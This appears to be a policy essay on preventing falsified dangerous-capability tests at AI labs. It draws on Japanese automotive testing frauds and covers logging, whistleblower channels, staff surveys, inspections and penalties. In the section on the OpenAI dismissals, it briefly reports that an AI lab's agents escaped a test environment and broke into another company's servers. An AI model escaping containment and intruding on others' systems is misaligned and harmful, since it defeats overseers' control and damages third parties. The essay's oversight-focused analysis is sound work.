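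A complete log exposes missing runs and changes of model, as long as all the testing happens inside the logging system. American rules for drug makers have required secure, time-stamped electronic records since 1997, but inspectors have still found laboratories that first tested samples unofficially and recorded only a later, satisfactory test. An AI lab can make this difficult by giving testers access to the model, especially any version without safeguards, only through the logging system. It can also compare the logs with its records of computing use and ask for an explanation of any heavy use without logged tests.

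Testers often discover dangerous abilities by trying odd ideas, and logging can make them reluctant to do so. They should therefore be free to explore, provided they mark those runs as exploratory. A low exploratory score should never replace the result of the planned test, but if an exploratory run reveals a dangerous ability, the lab must report it and follow it up.

### Protecting the records

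Nobody who needs a particular result should be able to edit the log. Kobe Steel's staff could change readings after they had entered them. In a better system, testers can add corrections, each with a name and a reason, but cannot erase the original. At Toyota Industries, the successor would then have seen the true soot readings next to the altered ones.

The person who administers the system can usually get around its restrictions. To guard against this, the lab can require two people from different departments to approve any change to the system, and keep a copy where neither can reach it. These precautions cannot detect information that was false from the start. If a tester writes a careless prompt or loads the wrong model, the system will still store the results of that bad test.

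Timestamps make later changes to the log detectable. Each day the lab can compute a hash of the new entries together with the previous day's hash, and send it to an outside evaluator. Changing an old entry changes that day's hash and every later one, so they no longer match the evaluator's copies. If Chubu's contractor had done this, the regulator could have spotted data that the company rewrote after May 2025. A timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain date, so it can't expose a result that someone invented on the day of the test.

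### Rebuilding the result and reporting every run

Before publication, a second team should calculate the headline score from the raw logs and the registered plan, without seeing the first team's result. This takes much less work than repeating the tests and would catch arithmetic errors, altered spreadsheets and runs that the first team left out without a valid reason.

The second team also needs to check the scoring, or it will repeat any scoring mistakes. If 5 percent of the scores are wrong, a random sample of 60 answers has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong score. Even if the two teams' results match exactly, the test may still have been poor, because the model may have had too little time or a poor set of tools.

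The published report should account for every run in the plan, including invalid ones. European rules already require something similar of engine makers, who must submit any endurance data they want to disregard and explain why it is invalid. Toyota Industries broke this rule on its 2020 construction engine by leaving out such data. The rule is sound, but authorities need a complete list of runs to notice when data is missing.

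For each test, a lab could publish a short table showing how many runs it planned, completed and declared invalid, and why it declared them invalid. The table could also give the number of successes and attempts for each task, and the scores for one attempt and for many. Readers would then see a score of 5 percent for one attempt next to 64 percent for many, and the lab would have to explain which it considers relevant. Few people will read the whole table, but one careful reader can be enough to find a problem. The lab should publish the table by the time it releases the model. If it later corrects the table, it should keep the original available.

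### Hazardous test content

Labs have good reasons to keep some test material secret. A detailed transcript of a biology test may contain the instructions that safeguards are meant to block. If test questions become public, they can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores will then be a poor measure of their ability.

These reasons apply to the test questions and answers, but seldom to the numbers. A terrorist learns almost nothing from knowing that a lab gave its model 20 attempts, declared three runs invalid or tested an earlier version. Some numbers are sensitive, such as a breakdown by pathogen that reveals where a model is most useful. In such cases, a lab can combine the sensitive categories and say that it has done so.

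Someone without a stake in the release has to read the material withheld from the public. A government institute or a biosecurity organization with secure facilities could examine the full logs, confirm that the public figures match them, and publish a short statement of what it checked. Outsiders would have to trust this reviewer's judgement, and few people have both the expertise and permission to see the material. The lab can at least publish a hash of the unredacted report, so that a later reviewer can confirm they have the same document the first one read.

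## Making it safe to report a problem

A complete test log can expose an altered figure, but it will seldom show that a manager hinted a test had gone on long enough. Usually only the people involved know that. Employees at Daihatsu and Mitsubishi Electric knew about falsified tests for years, but neither company's hotline for reporting misconduct uncovered the fraud.

### Daihatsu's hotline

Daihatsu's audit department had run a hotline called "Employees' Voice" since 2002. Employees used it 1,968 times between January 2011 and June 2023, and the chairman, president and vice president received a monthly report on all the cases. Yet Daihatsu's third-party committee found that nobody had used the hotline to report the fraud, apart from some suggestions that touched on its causes. An insider instead went to an outside body, which alerted Daihatsu. The company's first announcement, in April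 2023, mentioned an "internal report", which could give the impression that the hotline had worked.

The committee thought employees distrusted the hotline because of how Daihatsu handled their reports. In 2022 the company investigated about 40 percent of them, and it passed about 60 percent of those investigations to the department where the problem had arisen. So the auditors themselves looked into about 16 of every 100 reports. A department that investigates itself may play down the problem or look for the person who complained. One employee wrote that the auditors merely contacted the department's managers, who then covered things up or hunted for the informant. This is one person's account, but employees rely on such stories when they decide whether to use a hotline.

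People who fear such a hunt will prefer to stay anonymous. Daihatsu did not tell anonymous callers the outcome, even when it had their contact details, partly because it considered anonymous reports less credible. These callers could not tell whether anyone had looked into the matter. The committee recommended telling them the outcome and giving more investigations to people outside the department concerned. It did not want the auditors to handle every case, because that would have required a much larger audit department.

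A better hotline might still have failed. Crash testing was a small field that few outsiders understood, so many of the people who knew about the fraud had probably taken part in it and would have had to report themselves.

At Mitsubishi Electric's Nagasaki Works, far more people knew. Some told the company's investigative committee that whoever spoke up lost out, because that person usually had to organize the fix on top of their normal work. One employee suspected that the company would identify anonymous callers to the hotline, and had never heard of it solving a problem. Another thought the hotline was for harassment and mental health.

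### Mitsubishi Electric's staff survey

In July 2021, Mitsubishi Electric's committee surveyed 55,302 people, nearly all of them the company's own employees in Japan, instead of waiting for more complaints. They sent their answers to an outside consulting firm, and the committee promised on the form that only it would read them. The form also gave an address for reporting any harassment that followed.

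The survey asked whether respondents knew of any past or present quality problem. People who falsify tests often don't think it is wrong, so the survey listed examples, such as passing a product on a fourth measurement when the rules allowed only three. Anyone who answered yes had to say how they knew, which managers knew, and whether they had told anyone.

The response rate was 93 percent, and 2,244 people reported a problem. With interviews and other tips, the committee had 2,362 matters to investigate, according to Mitsubishi Electric, and it reported 197 cases of misconduct, or one for every 12 matters. Several people often reported the same problem, and some reported problems that the company had already announced, so the remaining matters were not all false alarms.

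Employees could also write directly to the committee's lawyers. By October 1, 2021, only eight reports of misconduct had arrived that way, although they went to the same outsiders during the same crisis. At Daihatsu, 3,642 people answered the committee's survey, but the committee's hotline, which was open for about three weeks to all employees of Daihatsu and 46 Japanese subsidiaries, received five reports. These comparisons exaggerate the effect of asking, since someone who has filled in a survey has little reason to write again. Still, they suggest that employees are more likely to report problems when someone asks them.

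Asking every employee about problems on a form should reveal more than a hotline does. Calling a hotline takes initiative and makes the caller stand out, whereas everyone returns the form. An employee can also hide a problem from a hotline by not calling, but would have to lie on the form to hide it. There is less to gain from hiding it, too, because colleagues answering the same question may reveal it anyway.

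The survey also bypassed the managers who had blocked earlier inquiries. According to the summary of the committee's report, the head of the Kani plant decided in 2017 not to report false safety registrations to the larger works that supervised the plant. The plant head expected repairs to take a long time and the plant to lose months of shipments.

The timing also encouraged candor, because newspapers had already exposed the misconduct at Nagasaki and the president had announced that he would resign. A company that sends out the same survey every year, when there is no scandal, should expect less candid answers.

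### Leniency

The company promised not to discipline anyone who used the July survey to report a problem. In June, when it surveyed the 232 employees of the Kani plant, it had promised only to take a confession into account when deciding on punishment, and had said it would deal severely with anyone who hid something. The company and its lawyers had worried that under a full amnesty a manager could confess and go unpunished, while a subordinate who had kept quiet out of loyalty to that manager would be punished. They accepted this risk in July to make it as easy as possible to come forward.

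The results don't show how much the promise helped. At Kani, 48 people reported a problem, about 23 percent of those who replied. In the company-wide survey, which offered a full amnesty, the figure was about 4 percent. Kani probably had more problems to report, because it was already at the center of a scandal. Its result still shows that people will come forward without a complete amnesty.

Volkswagen offered leniency without running a survey of this kind. In November 2015, it gave employees until the end of the month to come forward about the emissions fraud without risking dismissal, and about 50 did, according to press reports.

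A permanent amnesty could encourage people to break a rule and confess afterward. The American aviation regulator avoids this by limiting what it forgives. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. The regulator generally waives the penalty for a violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not if it was deliberate or criminal. An AI lab could make the same offer to a tester who loaded the wrong model or stopped a run too early, and reserve full amnesty for a crisis.

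### Research on silence and retaliation

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, mostly young professionals, about what they told their superiors. Thirty-four said they had at least once kept an important concern to themselves. They feared that speaking up would make them look like troublemakers or damage a relationship, and many thought it would change nothing.

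The last reason may matter more than managers assume. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from unfair treatment, surveyed them in 1992 and 2010. In both years, about a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and thought they had been identified said they had experienced threats or reprisals. But in 2010, employees said they cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about any unpleasant consequences for themselves. If those answers were sincere, Daihatsu's failure to tell callers the outcome of their reports was a serious fault.

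But people are poor judges of what they would do. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange (2012) asked 149 students in Amsterdam to recommend a plainly harmful experiment to their friends. The researchers left the students alone with a form for reporting the study to an ethics committee, and about 9 percent used it. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, almost 65 percent predicted that they would report the study. So a lab should not rely much on a survey in which its staff say they would speak up.

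Employees who speak up often suffer for it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, 7 percent. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or lost important responsibilities. The sample leaves out companies that listened and corrected the problem privately, so the 82 percent figure overstates the risk of an ordinary internal report.

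The best evidence on how to ask comes from an experiment by Laura Boudreau and colleagues (2023) at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed workers by phone about harassment by supervisors. When asked directly, 9.9 percent of workers reported threats and 1.5 percent reported physical harassment. For another group, the software recorded some answers as complaints at random, whatever the worker had said, and the interviewers explained that a recorded complaint therefore didn't show that the worker had made one. In that group, reports of threats were 45 percent more common, and reports of physical harassment were almost four times as common. Spending time building rapport made no significant difference, so a guarantee that workers could understand seems to have helped more.

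### Legal protection for AI staff

In May 2024, *Vox* reported that departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. The company removed it and released most former employees from the promise. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about risks from AI. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

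California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap. It protects frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a tester could report a falsified result as a violation. A weak test that the lab describes accurately is harder to fit into either category.

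The tester can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform officers and directors every quarter. The monthly updates would have corrected one of the faults at Daihatsu, but the other could recur because the law does not stop a lab from handing the investigation to the team concerned.

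European protection covers more people. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of its AI Act, and it protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. Companies with 50 or more workers need an internal channel and must normally respond to a report within three months. People can also go straight to the authorities, and the European AI Office, which supervises the largest models, has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. It is less clear how much this helps a tester working for an American company in San Francisco.

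A federal bill would extend protection across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors, protect reports of substantial dangers even if no law was broken, and prevent companies from making employees sign these rights away.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied in an open letter that they had mishandled sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed the letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee.

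OpenAI said the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called this a breach of trust, said its work requires a high degree of trust, and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

The researchers describe their conduct differently. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before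 sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The letter also warned that OpenAI's communications about the case had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can share something that a legitimate rule forbids, and a company can enforce that rule selectively against people whose views have become inconvenient. To judge, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy said about it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff.

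A 2024 dispute between OpenAI and Leopold Aschenbrenner, another of its researchers, is just as hard to judge. Aschenbrenner had sent the board a memo criticizing the company's security. He said OpenAI later dismissed him for sharing a planning document with outside researchers, and that he had removed the sensitive parts first. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

OpenAI has good reasons not to publish personnel files, but it could let an outside lawyer, chosen by the independent directors, read the evidence and publish a conclusion. The directors could also have an outside firm ask staff whether they have become afraid to speak up.

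### A channel to the board and one to a regulator

Reports to a lab's hotline should go to a committee of outside directors, who assign each investigation to somebody outside the team concerned. Daihatsu's top executives saw every hotline report, but they were also responsible for the schedule behind the fraud, and employees may have doubted that they wanted to hear about the fraud. Software can give people who report anonymously a private mailbox where they can receive questions and learn the outcome. The directors will receive many complaints about pay and difficult colleagues, so they need staff to sort the reports. Those staff should not be able to close a report about testing without a director's agreement.

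Some employees won't trust any channel that the company runs, as the Daihatsu case showed. They need a regulator who understands their reports. A prosecutor's office may not know whether eight attempts were too few for a biology test, so it might set the complaint aside. California's attorney general could ask technical specialists in government for help, provided they also keep the reporter's identity secret.

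### Contact with outside evaluators

SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely report. A tester who tells an evaluator such as METR that a test was too weak therefore depends for protection mainly on the lab's own rules.

The lab and the evaluator should agree in writing on what staff may discuss with the evaluator without asking first, including how the lab ran its tests, what it left out, and any pressure to change a result. For other material, an employee could ask a security officer outside the product team, who would have to answer within two working days. The lab could not fire employees who followed these rules for what they had said. If it wanted to dismiss someone who had spoken to an evaluator in the past six months, an outside lawyer would first check the reasons.

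Managers may object that poor performers could protect themselves from dismissal by arranging a meeting with METR. The review should therefore be quick, and it should stop a dismissal only if it finds the stated reason unsupported. The review would also help honest employers, who could cite its independent finding if a former employee accused them of retaliation.

### Confidentiality and security

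AI labs have more to protect than most employers. An employee who leaks a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could give a rival or a criminal a copy of the model. Notes from a biology test may contain dangerous instructions. A right to disclose anything in the name of safety would therefore create new dangers and be unworkable for security teams.

Employees can report most concerns about testing without revealing such material. An employee does not need to name a pathogen or hand over a file to report that the lab stopped a test early or discarded five runs. If the evidence is dangerous, the employee can tell the regulator or evaluator where to find it, so that they can examine it on the lab's premises. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects people who reveal commercial secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer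 in order to report suspected lawbreaking. It does not protect disclosures to an evaluator or a journalist.

Vague rules are the greater problem, because if a policy forbids sharing "sensitive information" without defining it, careful employees will stay silent and the company can find a violation in almost any useful conversation. A lab should list what staff may never share, such as weights, passwords and dangerous biological details, and say who can approve sharing the rest. If a named person approves an edited document before an employee shares it, the employee and the company both have a record of what was approved.

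### Staff surveys and published counts

Every few months, a lab can ask its test staff whether anyone has asked them to stop a run early, change a score or leave out a tool, and whether they had enough time. Mitsubishi Electric's list of specific examples is a better model for these questions than a general question about safety culture. The results of Daihatsu's quality survey apparently went no higher than department heads, so an outside firm should collect the answers and send the results to the independent directors.

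Anonymity is difficult in a small team, because a colleague may recognize the details. The Bangladeshi method helps less here than in a factory. Suppose software changes 20 percent of the "no" answers to "yes". If 5 percent of 1,000 employees have a real concern, the survey will record about 240 complaints. The lab can work back to the true share with

true share = (recorded share − 0.2) / 0.8 = (0.24 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 5 percent.

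Suppose a survey protects the people who answer it by recording some false complaints at random. In a team of 40 with two real concerns, it might record nine or ten complaints on average, compared with eight if nobody has a concern. Chance alone often produces a larger difference, so a small team would do better to have an outsider interview everyone, including those with nothing to report. That way, being interviewed doesn't suggest that someone has raised a concern.

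Labs should also publish how many concerns they receive. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports that reach the state under SB 53, but this will not include concerns that stay inside a company. A high number can be a good sign, although the public may take it as a bad one. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analyzed more than a million internal reports at American companies and found that companies whose employees used the hotline more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. The hotline may not be the cause, since better-run companies may simply attract more reports, but a low number still doesn't prove that a company is behaving well.

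Readers can learn little from a total alone, as Daihatsu's 1,968 reports showed. The lab should also report how many concerns were about testing, how many of those someone outside the team investigated, how many it confirmed, and how many of the people who raised them left within a year. These figures could identify someone in a small lab, so small labs may have to combine several years' figures or give ranges. The outside directors should still see the exact numbers.

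## Government checks, corrections and penalties

A company's directors may learn of a falsified test through surveys and hotlines but still keep it from the government. Yet regulators have often relied on companies to report themselves. In April 2016 Japan's transport ministry asked carmakers whether they had run their exhaust and fuel economy tests properly. The truck maker Hino, a Toyota subsidiary, said it had, and kept selling engines with falsified results for nearly six more years.

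### How Hino's cheating began

From 2006, the Japanese government cut the tax on heavy vehicles that already met a fuel economy target for 2015. In November 2005, a retired Hino vice president who had stayed on as technical adviser wanted the company's large E13C engine to qualify. People at Hino treated the adviser's instructions as orders. In mid-December the engine was still about 5 percent short of the target, but a few days later the developers told a senior managing director that they expected to meet it. Hino's special investigation committee found that they then took no adequate steps to do so.

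The testers had to deal with the gap in April 2006, shortly before official examiners came to watch the fuel test. The rules allow measuring instruments to be off by up to 2 percent, so the testers set the fuel flow meter and the engine's tachometer at the most favorable end of that range. They were still about 1 percent short, so one of them changed the flow meter's calibration further. The engine passed in front of the examiners in May. When the examiners asked for another test a week later, the testers used a different bench and changed the calibration by far more than 2 percent.

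Planners based the targets for later engines on the false figure. They would ask for fuel economy 3 percent better than the last E13C. Engineers could make a real 3 percent improvement and still miss the declared value, because the starting point was about 5 percent too high. Only a few people in the testing department knew why, and they felt unable to tell anyone else. Over three generations of the engine, the gap between declared and actual fuel economy grew from 4.9 percent to as much as 9.2 percent.

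Hino's staff also falsified exhaust endurance tests, much as Toyota Industries did. For one off-road engine in 2017 and 2018, they needed readings from three points in the engine's life. They took eight readings at 1,000 hours and entered them as if they came from 125, 1,000 and 2,000 hours, so the engine appeared to hardly age. The first real reading at 2,000 hours was 1.008 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, almost twice the upper limit of 0.53. Later readings were within the limit, but only after staff had replaced an airflow sensor. The committee could not tell whether the engine had deteriorated or the measurement was faulty.

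### The false assurance of May 2016

The ministry asked its question in 2016 because Mitsubishi Motors had just admitted manipulating fuel economy data. At Hino, the testing department that had cheated also collected the records for the answer. Some records were missing, and others did not match the figures in Hino's applications. Staff invented data to fit the applications or altered the data they had. On May 17, Hino told the ministry it had found nothing improper.

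The transport ministry later concluded that Hino's executives had not known about the cheating. If so, they believed the false assurance they passed on. When a regulator questions a company, the people who did the work usually write the answer. The ministry would have been more likely to learn the truth if it had chosen a few tests itself and asked for the original readings, although staff willing to invent data might have invented those too.

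That September, the ministry changed its rules to make clear that a false entry in an application carried a penalty. In December, Hino's testers adjusted the flow meter again for another witnessed test of the E13C.

### What inspectors found after the committee had reported

Hino reported problems with four engines on March 4, 2022. Ministry inspectors arrived three days later, and the ministry revoked all four engines' approvals before the end of the month. On August 2, after its committee had finished, Hino reported misconduct in the endurance tests of 12 of the 14 engines it was then making and admitted that its 2016 answer had been false. The Japan Times (2022) reported that the ministry ordered a recall of about 20,900 trucks and buses that day, and that the falsification went back as far as 2003.

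Inspectors returned on August 3. By August 22 the ministry had found another violation, which affected all seven truck and bus engines in production. The rules required at least two exhaust measurements at each point in an endurance test, and at some points Hino had made only one. The seven included a small engine that had until then seemed compliant and was the only one Hino was still shipping. Toyota had sold about 19,000 light trucks with this engine. Hino stopped shipping it. Violations now affected all 14 of Hino's current engines.

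Hino said it had not fully understood the rule. That may be true, and a missing measurement is less serious than an invented one. But the committee had spent nearly five months on the case without reporting the problem, while officials who knew the rule found it in under three weeks by comparing the number of measurements with the number required. In its September 9 order, the ministry said at least 120,000 vehicles broke the exhaust standards or used more fuel than advertised.

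The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discovered Hino's violations by testing the company's engines itself, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hino Motors, a Toyota Subsidiary, Agrees to Plead Guilty*. Because the EPA did not rely on Hino's records, forging them could not change the emissions it measured.

### The survey of 85 firms

After the Hino case, the ministry again asked other companies to report on their own testing. In April 2022 it announced that six of seven makers and importers of trucks and buses, including Toyota, had found nothing improper, while the seventh, Scania, needed more time. The ministry had asked only about endurance and fuel economy tests, so Toyota's answer may have been true, even though the company later admitted to false results in crash tests.

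In the much broader survey of January 2024, the ministry told 85 companies with type approvals to look for any kind of misconduct in their applications. Mazda checked all 2,403 of its tests from the period under review, according to a company statement in Automotive World. By the end of May, Mazda, Yamaha, Honda, Suzuki and Toyota had admitted violations. For example, Mazda had rewritten engine software for power tests, and Honda had entered false figures in noise tests for 22 older models. Fortune (2024) reported that Mazda's chief executive blamed the violations on employees misreading unclear manuals, not on malice or a cover-up. The final count in August was five companies with misconduct out of the 85.

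A broad question evidently works better than a narrow one, and so does asking soon after a scandal. But members of the ministry's expert panel concluded at their June 2024 meeting that if companies had found years of misconduct only because the government told them to look, their own audits and reporting systems were probably not working.

### Toyota's missing cases

In its first report, Toyota admitted violations on seven models. Some involved tests that were harsher than the rules required, such as rear-collision tests with a barrier weighing 1,800 kilograms instead of about 1,100. Other violations were harder to defend, such as using a timer to fire the airbags on the Crown because testers feared that faulty wiring in the prototype would stop the airbags from working.

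Toyota said on July 5 that it had finished checking ten years of approvals for its domestic models and had found no new cases. On July 31 the ministry said that inspectors had found violations on seven more models and that Toyota had misdescribed two of the earlier ones. Bloomberg's *Toyota Hit With First Corrective Order for Skirting Safety Tests* (2024) quoted an official who called the irregularities "extensive and intentional".

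Toyota published a list of the new cases. Testers had reused a bumper from an earlier test and rounded down a collision speed to bring it within the permitted range. For the Camry, they had tested a different steering wheel from the declared one and reported the result with photographs of the declared one. The most recent case was from 2023.

Six of the seven extra models had approvals from foreign authorities, which may explain why a search of domestic models missed them, but not why it missed the Noah and Voxy minivans, which had Japanese approval. Nothing published suggests that Toyota deliberately hid the seven. But even with its resources, Toyota missed as many models as it found when it searched its own records.

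| Company | What it had reported | What inspectors added |
|---|---|---|
| Hino, 2022 | 12 of 14 current engines | A further violation on all seven truck and bus engines, bringing the total to 14 of 14 |
| Daihatsu, 2023–24 | 142 cases | 14 cases |
| Toyota, 2024 | 7 models | 7 models, and corrections to two of the first seven |
| Mazda, Yamaha, Honda and Suzuki, 2024 | 31 models | Nothing |

Self-reports have some value, since inspectors found nothing to add to four of these seven. The greater weakness is that the inspections the ministry announced after the survey covered only the five companies that had confessed, so the table doesn't show how many of the other 80 had answered correctly.

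### How the ministry tightened its checks

The government has changed its checks after each scandal, usually to block the method that companies had just used. After the Mitsubishi Motors case, officials began taking cars from production lines during audits to compare them with the approved model. A 2017 law allowed the ministry to revoke an approval that a company had obtained dishonestly.

In 2017 and 2018, Nissan, Subaru and Suzuki admitted that unqualified workers had been doing final inspections of new cars. According to the ministry's panel, companies had sent these workers away from the inspection line on audit days, so the auditors saw only qualified staff. The ministry responded by auditing without notice. Unannounced audits work against this kind of staging because a factory cannot retrain its workers in an hour, but they are less effective against a false certificate from three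 years ago because the company doesn't need to prepare it for the audit.

After the Hino case, the ministry required makers to submit details of each endurance test, including when they measured the exhaust, how often, and which parts they replaced. At witnessed fuel tests, examiners now compare the flow meter's setting with its calibration certificate, which would have caught Hino's trick in 2006. Because cheaters will look for a setting that examiners don't check, the ministry also told examiners to look for other adjustments that could affect a result.

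To break this pattern, the panel proposed in December 2024 that companies be required to commit to legal compliance in their management policy, name a board-level officer responsible for all certification work and a manager responsible for each new model, and report on how well their internal controls work. A named officer can't easily blame an engineer for a schedule the officer approved. The panel also proposed tests of mass-produced vehicles, with more frequent checks for companies whose controls look weak, and closer scrutiny of past offenders.

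The ministry put several of these proposals into its regulations on March 31, 2025.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Proof of preventive measures in an offender's first application after a correction order | In force since April 1, 2025 |
| Fuller documents when an offender changes an approved model | In force since April 1, 2025 |
| Revised examination fees, partly to pay for fraud prevention | In force since January 1, 2026 |
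| Outline of internal controls with each application | In force since April 1, 2026 |
| Tests of mass-produced vehicles, with results reported to the state | In force since April 1, 2026 |
| Named board-level officer | Not mentioned in the ministry's announcement, though the outline of controls may cover it |
| Outside evaluation of internal controls | Encouraged, and possibly compulsory later |
| Surcharges, and temporary bans on new applications | Left for further study |

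The tests of mass-produced vehicles are weaker than they sound because the new regulations have the makers do the testing and report the results, whereas the EPA tested Hino's engines itself. Still, makers can no longer rely on a prototype alone, and a false report would add a second offense to the first. The outline of internal controls has a similar limit, because a company can describe an excellent system that nobody uses. The panel knew this and wanted outside evaluators to check the systems, but it could not yet say who would be qualified.

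### How many records an inspector should check

An inspector who cannot read every test record can still learn a lot from a random sample. If 5 percent of a company's records are false, a sample of 30 has about a 79 percent chance (1 − 0.95^30) of including at least one false record, and a sample of 59 has about a 95 percent chance. The total number of records hardly affects these chances, so inspecting a large company this way need not take much longer than inspecting a small one.

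Rare fraud is much harder to find. If only 1 percent of the records are false, the inspector must check about 299 for the same 95 percent chance. Suppose five of Mazda's 2,403 tests were false, one for each model it reported. A random check of 59 tests would have had only about a 12 percent chance of finding any of them. A clean sample is good evidence that a company doesn't falsify its tests habitually, but it does little to rule out a few false ones.

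The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognize every false record they see, but the figures in Hino's fuel test reports agreed with one another. If inspectors recognize only half of the false records, they need to check about 119 records instead of 59 to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. They should also choose the records themselves on the day of the inspection, and ask for the original readings as well as the certificates.

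### When falsification pays

In the simplest model of deterrence, falsifying a test pays when

gain > chance of detection × penalty.

The penalty here means everything the company loses if it is caught, including fines, lost sales and recalls. Hino's American case gives a rough idea of the amounts. The EPA's *Court Sentences Hino Motors Ltd., a Toyota Subsidiary, and Imposes Over $1.6B* (2025) puts the proceeds of the fraud at more than $1 billion. Hino's gain was smaller than that because of the cost of building the engines. If the gain was $200 million and the penalty $1.6 billion, cheating would have been profitable on average whenever the chance of detection was below 12.5 percent.

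A government cannot collect a larger penalty than a company can pay. The Justice Department based Hino's $525 million civil penalty on the company's financial condition. Once penalties reach that limit, regulators can only improve deterrence by catching more fraud. Catching more fraud may also deter more for the same effort than raising penalties. Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on corporate crime and found little evidence that legal penalties alone deter it. Combinations of measures, such as inspections plus penalties, worked better.

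The formula describes a company that weighs its options, but the Japanese frauds didn't begin that way. A tester with a deadline next week doesn't calculate the company's expected fine, and doesn't pay it either. If the yearly chance of detection is 5 percent, a company that cheats for 20 years has about a 64 percent chance of getting caught, but a tester who expects to change jobs in three years has only about a 14 percent chance of being caught before leaving. Fines can still help by giving executives a reason to pay for more time, spare cars and independent checkers.

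### After discovery

The ministry acted quickly once a company had confessed. On June 3, 2024, it told Toyota, Mazda and Yamaha to stop shipping the affected models still in production until officials had confirmed that they met the standards. Mazda and Yamaha could resume shipping at the end of June. All seven models in Toyota's first report also met the standards, and the company planned to restart production of the three current models in early September. The ministry also told foreign regulators about the six models those regulators had approved.

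It revoked approval only when a product failed the standards or the fraud was especially serious, as when Daihatsu altered the test vehicles for its small truck. Most of the retests in these cases found that the product met the standards. Stopping shipments before the retests was still reasonable, because until the results came in, nobody outside the companies knew which products were safe.

The American response was slower and far more expensive than Japan's. The EPA did not void the approvals of Hino's 2010–2019 engines until January 2025. Hino pleaded guilty, accepted a criminal fine of $521.76 million and may not import its diesel engines into the United States for five years. It must also repair trucks from 2017 to 2019 and pay for projects to offset the extra pollution, including replacing more than 35 old ship and locomotive engines. Few of the Japanese remedies addressed harm already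 done.

### Do penalties deter confession?

Measures that punish fraud also punish companies that admit it. Suppose a company discovers an old false certificate. Confessing would cost it 5 billion yen in halted shipments and retests, but the total would be 10 billion if inspectors found the certificate first. The company expects to save money by keeping quiet unless it thinks the chance of discovery is above 50 percent. If confessing cost only 2 billion yen, that threshold would fall to 20 percent.

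Toyota's case shows that a company can gain little by confessing. The three current models that Toyota itself reported were on hold for almost two months before the ministry cleared them. Toyota stopped shipping the Noah and Voxy minivans on July 29 because of the new findings, and the ministry had cleared them by July 31. The ministry may have cleared the minivans faster because they needed an easier test, but a manager at another company could reasonably conclude that confessing early gains nothing.

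A regulator can reward a firm for confessing by retesting its cars first and charging a lower fine, but it should not let a possibly dangerous car stay on sale. Since 2006, Japan's competition authority has waived or reduced fines for cartel members that report their cartel. The transport ministry has no such fine to reduce, because the panel put off the idea of surcharges. The panel argued that offenders had already lost heavily, that a surcharge does not make an unsafe car safe, and that a ban on new applications would hurt innocent suppliers and dealers. These are good reasons not to replace revocation with fines, but a surcharge with a large discount for self-reporting could still be useful alongside revocation.

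Leniency probably works only if inspectors might find the problem anyway. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) studied an American policy that reduces penalties for companies that report their own environmental violations. Companies were more likely to use it if regulators had recently inspected them. Inspecting a random sample of the 80 companies that reported no misconduct would therefore both check their answers and give every company a reason to answer the next survey carefully.

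### AI law in late 2026

No major AI law yet works like type approval, but the European Union comes closest to having an inspector. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and restrict their sale. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a lab that answered as Hino did in 2016 would risk a fine even if its model were harmless.

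California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers to make false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which protects honest mistakes but also makes a careless test hard to punish. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

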